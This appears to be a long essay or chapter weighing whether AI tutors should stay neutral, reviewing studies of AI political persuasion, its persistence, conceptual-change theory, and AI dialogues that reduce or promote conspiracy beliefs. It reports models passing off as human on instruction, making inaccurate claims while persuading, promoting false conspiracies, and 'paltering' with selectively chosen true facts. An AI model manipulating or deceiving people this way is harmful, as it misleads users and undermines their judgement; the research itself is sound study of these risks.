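The case for a strictly neutral tutor weakens if one-sided tutors hardly change what pupils think. Suppose pupils spent half an hour with a tutor that argued against raising the minimum wage, and their opinions didn't change. Neutrality would then prevent little harm, but it would still keep pupils from seeing a teacher reach a conclusion, which was Warnock's complaint. Critics of commissioned tutors would also have less to fear, though a faith school that paid for one might get little for its money. A large effect would strengthen the case for neutrality. It would also make it riskier to have tutors teach what the arguments support, because a tutor that wrongly treated a question as settled would mislead many pupils.

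### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person either to talk with a model that argues for one side or to a control group, which might chat with a model about a non-political topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

A persuading model's instructions can closely resemble a one-sided tutor's system prompt. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), GPT-4.1 tried to persuade Americans of the consensus view among academic economists over three rounds of conversation. It was told to choose its arguments and tone for maximum effect, end every reply except the last with a question, invent no evidence and "attempt to be perceived as a human".

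The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 59, the effect is 9 points. The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the regression to the mean that probably inflated Sway's figures.

An average shift in opinion does not show how many people moved or how far each of them moved. In a class of 30, an average shift of 9 points could mean that every pupil moved 9 points, or that nine pupils moved 30 points and the rest did not move. Some researchers instead count the people who end up on the model's side. This count includes a pupil who moves from 52 to 48 but not one who moves from 90 to 60, because only the first crosses the midpoint.

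*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also moved people to act, for example by signing petitions. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour, so opinion ratings alone can't show how much a conversation affects what people do.

Researchers measure persistence by asking both groups for their ratings again weeks or months later and dividing the remaining effect by the immediate one. An effect that falls from 9 points to 3 has a persistence of one third.

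### The Levers study

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind between December 2024 and May 2025. They recruited 42,357 UK adults through a website that pays people to take part in research. Some took part more than once, bringing the total to 76,977 participations. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

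Across all conditions, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points on average towards the model's side. People who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points.

Some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the written argument, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model. This supports the worry that a tutor that responds to pupils influences them more than a one-sided textbook does, at least on the same day.

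The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

| What they varied | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation |
| Training for persuasion | 2.3 points for open models, 0.6 for leading commercial ones |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points over "be as persuasive as you can" |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

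Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among the commercial models, whose makers had trained them further in different ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect to gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. A routine update to the model could therefore make a tutor noticeably more persuasive even if the tutor's developer had not changed the system prompt.

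For the persuasion training, the researchers taught a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. Selecting replies by predicted effect made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A movement that wanted a persuasive tutor would not need a leading AI company to cooperate, so the limits that model makers set for developers would not stop it.

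Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is some evidence against the fear that a tutor will find whatever persuades a particular child. The models had each participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and political party. A tutor that has talked to a pupil every day for a year has far more information about that pupil, so the result is only partly reassuring.

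The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Supplying information persuaded participants more than telling stories, appealing to their moral values or drawing out their views before arguing.

But the information was often wrong. A model with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to rely on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The errors don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive, because instructing a model to make things up added false claims without making it more convincing. The models may make these errors because they produce so many claims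 so quickly.

With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the average effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 points among people who had disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. Developers who aim only to make a tutor more convincing could therefore also make it less truthful.

### Elections

In 2025 *Nature* published similar experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. They randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters on the opposing side moved about 10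 points.

One plausible reason for the gap is that most Americans already knew both candidates well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier research that found voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. If the same is true of policies, a fifteen-year-old hearing about the minimum wage for the first time may be easier to persuade than an adult who has argued about it for years.

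Lin and colleagues judged the effects they measured to be larger than those of typical campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that this comparison is indirect because the figures for advertisements came from other studies with other participants. They therefore ran their own comparison with 12,988 Americans in August 2025.

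Four models argued either for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, or against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The table shows how many percentage points each persuader added to the share of people who agreed with its position.

| Persuader | For lower college fees | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
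| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human advocate on video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The human advocates were at a disadvantage because they appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while the median chatbot wrote 614 words and could respond to what people said. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the human figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The experiment therefore shows that these models beat a short advertisement, which is a much lower standard than a good teacher.

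A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, tested newer models. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 14.5%, Gemini 3 13.6% and Grok 4 10.7%. The models were more persuasive when arguing the liberal side of an issue than the conservative side, but different people heard each side, so differences between the two groups may explain the gap.

These experiments also cast doubt on the rule that facts persuade best. Telling the models to use information made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A developer therefore cannot assume that a prompt tested on one company's model will work the same way on another's.

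The models almost never refused to argue for the side they were assigned. In one conversation in the second experiment, Claude discussed both sides instead. A developer can apparently get a one-sided tutor on the minimum wage just by asking for one.

### Whether a model persuades better than a person

People who would let a Catholic school commission an AI tutor compare this to hiring a catechist. The comparison is weaker if the AI is much more persuasive than the catechist.

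Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no such difference. They asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about disputed Israeli policies, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Each participant then either chatted on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4-based bot, or read paragraphs written by one or the other, and knew which it was. Participants changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with the bot and 23.6% after chatting with a person. After reading, they changed 18.4% when the bot had written the text and 21.2% when a person had.

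The statistical tests favoured no effect of either partner or format. But each group had only 50 people, and the uncertainty range around the bot's 19.2% ran from 0.8% to 37.5%. Yes-or-no answers also can't show whether someone became less sure. The study had no group that answered twice without reading or discussing anything, so some of these changes may be people wavering on questions they found hard. The Levers study is much better evidence that conversation has an immediate advantage over text.

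Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding comparison between models and human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paired 6,923 people with either a model or a human persuader for text conversations, mostly about one of ten UK policies. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

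The models moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for canvassers and 8.3 for debaters. After two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the debaters still reached only 9.7. Of the people who had opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to a model, while 24% to 34% did after talking to a human.

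The models changed opinions more than the debaters did, largely because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters vanished. A developer could make a tutor's replies shorter and slower, which would probably reduce its influence on pupils' opinions about contested questions and might also make it easier for them to think.

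None of the human persuaders was a teacher talking to their own pupils. The debaters were strangers typing into a chat window, whereas a catechist may have known a child's family for years. The study shows that a model can be more persuasive than very skilled people in a text conversation, but not that it would be more persuasive than a catechist who knows the child.

All these models were set up to persuade. A commissioned tutor may only be told which view to hold. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case by having UK adults talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In two groups, the model was instructed to maintain one of these positions if it was tenable, but was not instructed to persuade. Opinions still moved towards the model's side in both groups, and moved further when that side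 was pro-feminist. The model flattered people and softened its disagreement in nearly every conversation, but this had no measurable link with how far opinions moved. A tutor may therefore shift learners' opinions even if its system prompt doesn't tell it to persuade.

### What is left after weeks and months

Levers contacted some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the group where 36% remained, the effect had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17.

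Among the people who came back, reading the 200-word argument had moved opinions by 6.05 points on the day, and 3.00 of those points remained when they returned. The conversation's advantage over the text had shrunk from nearly 3 points to less than a quarter of a point. If that holds for pupils, a tutor's effect may differ from a one-sided textbook's mainly in the first few days after a lesson. But a lead that small is within the margin of error, and a pupil can have a new conversation with a tutor the next day, while the textbook stays the same.

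Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer and found that most of the persuasion had disappeared. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 people rated the same issues again. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The models' remaining effect is hard to explain as participants politely giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because it lasted for months.

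Smaller studies of moral opinions found less fading, but over a shorter time. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), one model argued from moral rules and another from the consequences of actions. Two weeks later, the shift towards rules had partly faded, but the shift towards consequences had not clearly faded. Each group had only about 60 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect still present after two weeks. These results are relevant to moral questions such as euthanasia, but two weeks is too short to compare with a ten-month follow-up.

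### Ten sessions instead of one

Suppose an AI tutor argues against raising the minimum wage once a month for ten months, roughly a school year. Suppose also that each session has the effect found in the Levers study, a shift of 8.80 points on the day, of which 3.17 remain a month later. The total shift over the year depends on how the effects of successive sessions combine.

| Assumption | Shift just after the tenth session | Shift a month later |
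|---|---|---|
| Effects add up, and whatever survives the first month is permanent | 37.3 points | 31.7 points |
| Effects add up, but 64% of the total fades every month | 13.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Each session only restores the ground lost since the last one | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |

In the first row, each of the nine earlier sessions has left 3.17 points, and the tenth adds 8.80. In the second, the total after *n* sessions is 8.80 × (1 − 0.36ⁿ)/(1 − 0.36), which barely grows after the fourth session because each month's loss nearly equals the next session's gain. In the third, the pupil has already heard the tutor's case, and hearing it again only refreshes it.

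The effect in the second row probably fades too fast. If 64% of it disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet about 15% remained at the 2026 follow-up. Fading seems to slow down after the first weeks. If the effects of the sessions add up, and each of the nine earlier sessions keeps at least 15% of its effect, then a month after the last session the pupil would be between 15 and 32 points from where they started. If each session only restores the effect that has faded, the figure is about 3 points.

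A shift of 3 points would make strict neutrality look overly cautious, while a shift of 30 could leave most of an evenly divided class on the tutor's side. No study settles which figure is closer to the truth, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

Some evidence hints that the effects level off. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked people's positions during long conversations with a model and found that the positions changed less and less often, with few changes after about 20 turns. That was within a single session, however, and a pupil who returns after a month may be open to persuasion again. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed repeated sessions over a month, on questions with known answers. Participants agreed with the AI in 20.9% of cases at the start and 28.5% at the end, with no clear rise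 after the second week. Participants who agreed more during a conversation may also not have held a changed opinion afterwards.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to a course of lessons. In the study, 770 Italian adults each talked to the same model about the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, once a week for four weeks. After each session, they rated how much the conversation had changed their views. But everyone talked to a model, so there is no control group to show how much views would have changed without the conversations. People are also poor judges of how much they have changed. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four sessions, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked talking to the AI. With a control group and ratings of participants' views on the issue itself, this design would provide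 the missing test of whether repeated conversations change opinions.

### From paid adults to pupils

All of these participants were adults, and most were paid to take part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that sustained political conversations like these, which had a median length of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Most adults would leave early. A school, however, is one of the few places that can require someone to have such conversations repeatedly.

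Pupils also know less about policy than most adults. In the 2026 study, the models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. The difference is modest and the study covered only adults, but it suggests that a class new to the minimum wage would not be especially resistant to persuasion.

None of the models had a teacher's authority. A pupil may trust a tutor about euthanasia because it was right about algebra all year, and an experiment in which people talk to an unfamiliar model can't measure the effect of that trust. Parents and friends who disagree may weaken the tutor's influence, though friends are less likely to disagree if they all have the same tutor.

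Grades could affect the results in either direction. A pupil who thinks the tutor marks essays by their conclusions may argue for whichever one seems likely to earn a good grade without believing it, so a survey in class would overstate the change in opinion. But writing the essay could also change the pupil's mind. That kind of shift lasted better in the experiment by Gamba and colleagues than the effect of talking to GPT-4o did in the Levers study.

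## Whether the learner has been taught or merely persuaded

An opinion rating can't show why somebody changed their mind. Suppose two pupils' ratings each shift 9 points against raising the minimum wage after half an hour with an AI tutor. One pupil can now explain why an employer might hire fewer people at a higher wage, and knows which studies found this and which did not. The other changed their rating because they liked the tutor and couldn't think of any more objections.

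Science educators have faced a version of this problem for decades, because pupils often give the right answer in a test without changing what they believe.

### The four conditions for conceptual change

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, proposed the theory on which much later research builds. They started from philosophers who had asked when scientists give up one theory for another. Learners can usually fit new information into the ideas they already have, but sometimes they have to replace or reorganise a central idea. Posner and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen unless four conditions held. For a pupil who believes that species never change, the conditions might look like this:

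1. Dissatisfaction: the old idea leaves problems it cannot solve. The pupil can't explain why whales have hip bones.
2. Intelligibility: the pupil can grasp the new idea well enough to see how it would explain things. Animals with useful traits leave more offspring, so those traits spread.
3. Plausibility: the new idea seems able to solve the old problems, and it fits with other things the pupil knows, such as the great age of the Earth.
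4. Fruitfulness: the new idea opens up further questions. It might also explain why some bacteria survive antibiotics.

Posner and colleagues called learning "a rational activity", meaning that learners accept an idea because they see reasons for it. The researchers thought this was difficult. Few of the college students they interviewed after a unit on special relativity had noticed that any experiment conflicted with their older ideas. Students who do notice a conflict can reject the result, call it irrelevant, decide that science has nothing to do with the real world, or bend the result to fit what they already think. A real change of mind therefore tends to be slow and to involve many false starts.

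Posner and colleagues saw that a science course can indoctrinate. Students who lack the standards for judging a theory can accept it only for some other reason, such as that the textbook says it is true. They suggested making students aware of the assumptions behind a theory. They also wanted teachers to argue against students' ideas, as Socrates did, without becoming the students' opponents.

Pintrich, Marx and Boyle, in *Beyond Cold Conceptual Change*, thought this account left out too much of the learner. They added learners' goals, values, confidence in their own ability and beliefs about how much control they have over their learning. A pupil who only wants a good grade, for example, may learn the right answer without caring whether it is true. *On Warm Conceptual Change* gives some support to this view. The students who learned most about light, both immediately and later, had read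 a text that addressed their mistakes directly, were interested in the topic and had more advanced beliefs about scientific knowledge.

In the model Dole and Sinatra (1998) set out in *Reconceptualizing Change in the Cognitive Construction of Knowledge*, strong and lasting change requires the learner to think hard about the message. A learner who hardly thinks about it can still change weakly because of a peripheral cue, such as a likeable speaker. NCSE's *Cognitive Reconstruction of Knowledge Model*, a one-page chart of the theory, lists the qualities of a message that matter: whether it is comprehensible, coherent, plausible and "rhetorically compelling". A good campaign speech also has these qualities, so the model separates teaching from persuasion mainly by how hard the learner thinks about the message.

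### Understanding a theory and accepting it

Understanding evolution and accepting it don't always go together. In 1990 Beth Bishop and Charles Anderson reported tests of American college students taking biology as non-specialists. Many students wrongly thought that species gradually change because they need to. Students who believed in evolution explained it no better than those who didn't, either before or after the course. Later research found a closer connection. In a 2018 survey of American adults by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, people who knew more about evolution were more likely to accept it, even after the researchers allowed for religion and politics. But many people still understood evolution without accepting it, or accepted it without understanding it.

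One of the relativity students shows that a learner can accept a theory before understanding it. He had accepted Einstein's theory but wrongly concluded that two cameras passing each other and photographing the same clocks at the same instant would record different things. When the interviewer asked whether this bothered him, he said it had at first, but that he tended to agree with scientific data and was "game".

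The distinction suggests a different aim for each kind of question. On euthanasia, a tutor can require a pupil to understand the case on each side and let the pupil decide which, if either, to accept. On evolution, a teacher who follows the epistemic criterion would also want the pupil to accept the theory, but would pursue that only by giving reasons. Posner and colleagues wondered whether science courses could realistically do more than help students make sense of new theories. Persuasion experiments, by contrast, mostly measure whether people accept a claim.

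### Correcting myths about psychology

Teachers have long used refutation texts, which describe a false belief, state that it is false and explain the correct account. For example, a text might say that many people think we use only 10% of our brains, that this is wrong, and that scans show activity throughout the brain. Refutation texts often work better than ordinary textbook passages, but they give every reader the same argument, whatever their reasons for the belief.

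An AI tutor can ask for those reasons and answer them. Corbett and Tangen (2025) tested whether this helps in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*. They asked 375 adults to rate 16 myths about psychology from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The most popular myth was that people learn best when teaching matches their "learning style", such as visual or auditory. Each participant then explained why they believed the myth they had rated highest.

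The researchers randomly divided the participants into three equal groups. One group had three rounds of conversation about their myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Another read a textbook-style passage on the subject. The third chatted with the model about healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The table shows the average belief in the chosen myth among people who completed every survey.

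| Group | Before | Just after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Chat about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The third group's belief fell by 14 points in two months, although nobody had tried to correct it. This is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked each person's highest rating. After adjusting for this group and for starting beliefs, they found that the AI dialogue had lowered belief by about 37 points on the day and 20 after two months, and the passage by about 27 and 12. Roughly half of each effect persisted, a somewhat larger share than the Levers study found for political opinions after one month.

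The dialogue may have kept most of its advantage over the passage after two months. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the two converged, because the difference between them was no longer statistically reliable by then. But the estimated difference had shrunk only from 9.8 points to 8.1, and the uncertainty range ran from a 17-point lead for the dialogue to a 1-point lead for the passage.

The comparison was also not quite a fair test of refutation texts. The researchers told the model that wrote the passages to address each myth "indirectly", without mentioning or refuting it. Some passages called the belief a myth anyway, but the AI tutor always confronted it. Some of the tutor's advantage may come from that directness, and a printed text could be just as direct.

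Belief in the other 15 myths fell by only a few points, and by about the same amount in every group. Someone who stopped believing in learning styles was no more likely to doubt that handwriting reveals personality. The participants apparently learned something about one myth without becoming more critical of popular psychology in general.

### Deeper thinking or an easier message

Corbett and Tangen offer two explanations for the dialogue's early advantage. One is that it made people think harder, because they had to put their reasons into words and the tutor then pointed out where those reasons conflicted with the evidence. Seeing the conflict should produce the dissatisfaction Posner and colleagues described, whereas someone reading a passage can skim it and avoid noticing the conflict.

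The other explanation is fluency. People tend to believe messages that are easy to process, and a friendly tutor that uses familiar examples is easier to follow than a textbook. If so, belief would fall quickly, then gradually return as the feeling of clarity faded. Corbett and Tangen think the shrinking advantage fits this account, but it shrank so little that the evidence is weak.

The tutor's instructions leave open whether learners were taught or merely persuaded. They included presenting evidence and encouraging critical thinking, but also showing empathy, establishing its credibility, using vivid language, and describing people who had benefited from giving up the same belief. These last four techniques would work just as well for a tutor that was wrong.

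Participants' sense of having learned isn't good evidence that they were taught, either. On a 100-point scale, people who had discussed their myth with the tutor rated their confidence in explaining the topic at 76, compared with 63 for those who had read the passage. But people who had chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs gave the highest rating, 80. Talking to a model may make people feel that they understand whatever they discussed, or people may find it easier to feel confident about a subject like pets.

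Corbett and Tangen suggest comparing a live dialogue with a script that gives the same information but requires no input from the learner. If the dialogue did better, the learner's effort would be the likely reason. Asking learners to think aloud would also help show whether they were examining the evidence or just agreeing.

### What happened when the facts were removed

Corbett and Tangen adapted their method from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, for instance that the government had staged the September 11 attacks. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, while a control group discussed something else with the model.

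People's belief in their conspiracy theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another, a drop of about 20% from its original level. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not noticeably risen again two months later. Unlike participants in the psychology study, people also became slightly more sceptical of conspiracy theories that the model never mentioned. Corbett and Tangen suggest that the results differ because conspiracy theories support one another as parts of a wider outlook, while psychology myths are separate mistakes.

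Two details suggest that people were responding to good evidence. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief also did not fall in the few cases where a participant named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments. These cases were too few for a precise estimate, but a model that could talk people out of anything should have lowered belief in real conspiracies too.

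In *Just the facts* (2025), an experiment with 1,297 people, the same three researchers varied the conversation in eight ways to find out what produced the effect. The effect survived when the model announced that it wanted to change people's minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it only supplied information without trying to persuade. It disappeared when the model had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which reports another experiment with 955 people, found that the method worked even when participants thought the AI was human, so it doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

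This is the best evidence that a model can change minds by giving reasons, though personal replies may add to the effect of the facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. A five-turn dialogue lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the attack, compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something else.

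How long a belief lasts is a less useful sign, because an indoctrinated person's belief lasts too. Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue that the effect persisted for two months because people had seriously considered the arguments. This is plausible when the arguments are good, but persistence alone can't show that somebody has learned to judge.

### A physics tutor that admitted it might be wrong

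Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, tried the method on 165 undergraduates taking introductory physics at a North American university. They analysed the results of the 141 who had paid attention and spent enough time on the final test. Everyone took a test of common misconceptions about force and motion. One group then talked to GPT-4o about the questions they had got wrong, while the other discussed figures from the history of physics.

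The researchers presented the AI as a peer who could help but might get up to 40% of the questions wrong. This was accurate, since GPT-4o had answered 59% of the first test correctly by itself. On a second test of the same concepts, the students who had discussed their mistakes scored 73%, compared with 63% in the other group. Both groups had started at about 51%.

Six physics graduate students then read all 822 conversations about mistakes. The AI had explained the key concept clearly in about 55% of them and inaccurately in 11%. Students did about equally well on the matching question in the second test, however good the explanation had been. Weijers and colleagues suggest that discussing a concept matters more than being given a correct explanation of it. If so, a tutor could help pupils think even about questions where nobody can guarantee that its answers are right.

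The system prompt gave the AI the correct option for every question it discussed, though not a model explanation. A student could therefore simply have learned the right answer from a muddled conversation and recognised it in a similar question later. The second test came straight after the conversations, so the study can't show whether the students still understood the physics a month later.

The study also can't show whether the warning helped, because no group discussed their mistakes with the same AI without the warning. Students accepted the AI's explanation in 92% of conversations, and in 6% they seemed to accept a wrong explanation and learn the concept incorrectly. They didn't often disagree with the AI, though they may have been thinking critically in private.

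### The same skills used for false answers

If models changed minds only by giving good reasons, they should be much better at leading people to true answers than to false ones. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,242 Americans and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had corrected the psychology myths. People took a ten-question quiz, with a bonus for the highest scorers. Some took it alone, and others chatted about each question with Claude or with a person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right or wrong answer.

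Some questions tested general knowledge, some required forecasts about the following two weeks, and some included an invented answer option. One of the last type was whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language, and a persuader could describe Shiamesh culture at length even though it never existed.

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Those who took it with Claude got 82% right when Claude argued for correct answers and 55% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders, who could also win bonuses, had smaller effects in both directions. Participants knew their partner's advice might not be helpful, and they resisted more than half the time when Claude argued for a wrong answer.

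Claude argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, so its partners' overall accuracy was about 69%, slightly below that of people working alone. Yet they rated their confidence at 79 out of 100, compared with 67 for those working alone. If a one-sided tutor has a similar effect, pupils will leave the lesson feeling well informed whichever side it argued.

People weren't strongly committed to these answers and had only a few minutes to discuss each one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test on beliefs that matter more. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when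 arguing for it. The ordinary version had about the same effects.

Participants also rated the arguments for the theory stronger than those against it, and thought the two models were about equally unbiased. They could not check the claims as they talked. People may respond to evidence, as *Just the facts* suggests, and still be unable to tell it from something that only looks like evidence.

In a further experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for the theory, but lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not do so, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it had 64% of the ordinary model's effect, using mostly true claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this "paltering",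 the use of true statements to mislead.

### True facts chosen from one side

The instruction to be accurate worked fairly well because nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, so a model had few true facts to use in their favour. A contested question has plenty of true facts on each side. A one-sided tutor on the minimum wage could therefore persuade learners without the false claims that the most persuasive models made in the Levers study.

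Suppose that 20 equally good studies have tested whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, and that 10 found losses and 10 did not. Suppose also that a study finds losses 60% of the time if they are real and 40% of the time if they aren't. A tutor describes five of the studies, all of which found losses, to a pupil who starts out undecided. Each study multiplies the odds that the losses are real by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so together the five multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A pupil who reasons correctly from what the tutor has said will therefore be 88% sure that the losses are real.

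Everything the tutor said is true, and the pupil has reasoned correctly from it. But the 20 studies together support neither answer, so a pupil who saw them all should stay at 50%. A pupil who knew that the tutor had picked five favourable studies out of 20 should move only to about 51%, because a tutor could nearly always find five such studies whether or not the losses were real. The pupil is misled because they don't know how the tutor chose the studies.

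A one-sided tutor can also meet all four of Posner and colleagues' conditions. If a pupil wants a higher minimum wage because cleaners can't pay their rent, the tutor can make the pupil dissatisfied with that view by describing a cleaner who lost her job after the minimum wage rose. It can explain clearly how prices affect demand, show that the explanation fits what the pupil knows about shops, and apply it to rents or taxi fares. The pupil will have learned some real economics, but the tutor will have left out the employers who can absorb a higher wage and the cleaners who kept their jobs and were better off.

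A developer could easily adapt Corbett and Tangen's tutor to argue one side of a contested question. Its instructions contain a space for the misconception it should correct. If the developer wrote "the minimum wage should rise" there, the tutor would ask for the pupil's reasons, answer them and repeat. A refutation text has the same weakness because its format presents one answer as false. That helps to correct the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, but it is misleading on a question such as euthanasia.

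### Tests that could separate teaching from persuasion

Opinion ratings can't show whether pupils were taught or merely persuaded, so researchers would have to look at what pupils can do with their belief afterwards. Nobody appears to have tried the tests below on pupils taught by a one-sided tutor, but parts of them come from existing experiments.

A harder version of Sway's quiz could ask pupils, a month after the lessons, to write the best case for the answer their tutor opposed. Supporters of that answer would judge whether they accept each pupil's case as their own, without knowing which tutor the pupil had used. A pupil who has heard the other side only through the tutor's rebuttals will probably write something its supporters don't recognise. Good writers will do better whatever they have learned, so researchers would have to compare randomly assigned groups, including one taught by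 a balanced tutor.

This test would catch a tutor that hides the other side, but a pupil can describe an opposing case perfectly without ever considering that it might be right. Researchers could therefore also give each pupil an unfamiliar study that either supports or opposes the tutor's answer and is either well or badly designed. Pupils who weigh reasons should change their views more in response to a well-designed study, whichever side it supports. If the one-sided tutor's pupils were more likely than other pupils to accept weak studies that agreed with the tutor and dismiss strong ones that didn't, the lessons would have damaged their judgement and come close to indoctrination, however well those pupils could argue.

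A developer could test the tutor by having it argue the opposite side to another group. On a settled question, a tutor that relies on good reasons should succeed far more often when it argues for the truth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed this test in the quiz, where it lowered accuracy by 15 points when arguing for wrong answers and raised it by 12 when arguing for right ones. GPT-4o failed it on conspiracy theories until the researchers told it to be accurate. If a tutor moved one class 9 points towards a rise in the minimum wage and another class 9 points against it, its success would be no evidence for either answer.

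Finally, researchers could tell pupils about the tutor's instructions and show them what it had left out. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did something similar for people whom GPT-4o had drawn towards a conspiracy theory. They admitted the deception and had a model correct the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. A student who has learned Newton's laws should still believe them after finding out that the tutor was instructed to teach them, because the reasons for them still hold. A pupil who was 88% sure that a higher minimum wage costs jobs should drop to about 50% on seeing all 20 studies. That drop would show that the tutor had given the pupil a false picture of the evidence, but also that the pupil could still respond to reasons, so it would be less worrying than if the pupil had stayed at 88%.

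## What years of one-sided teaching by people have done

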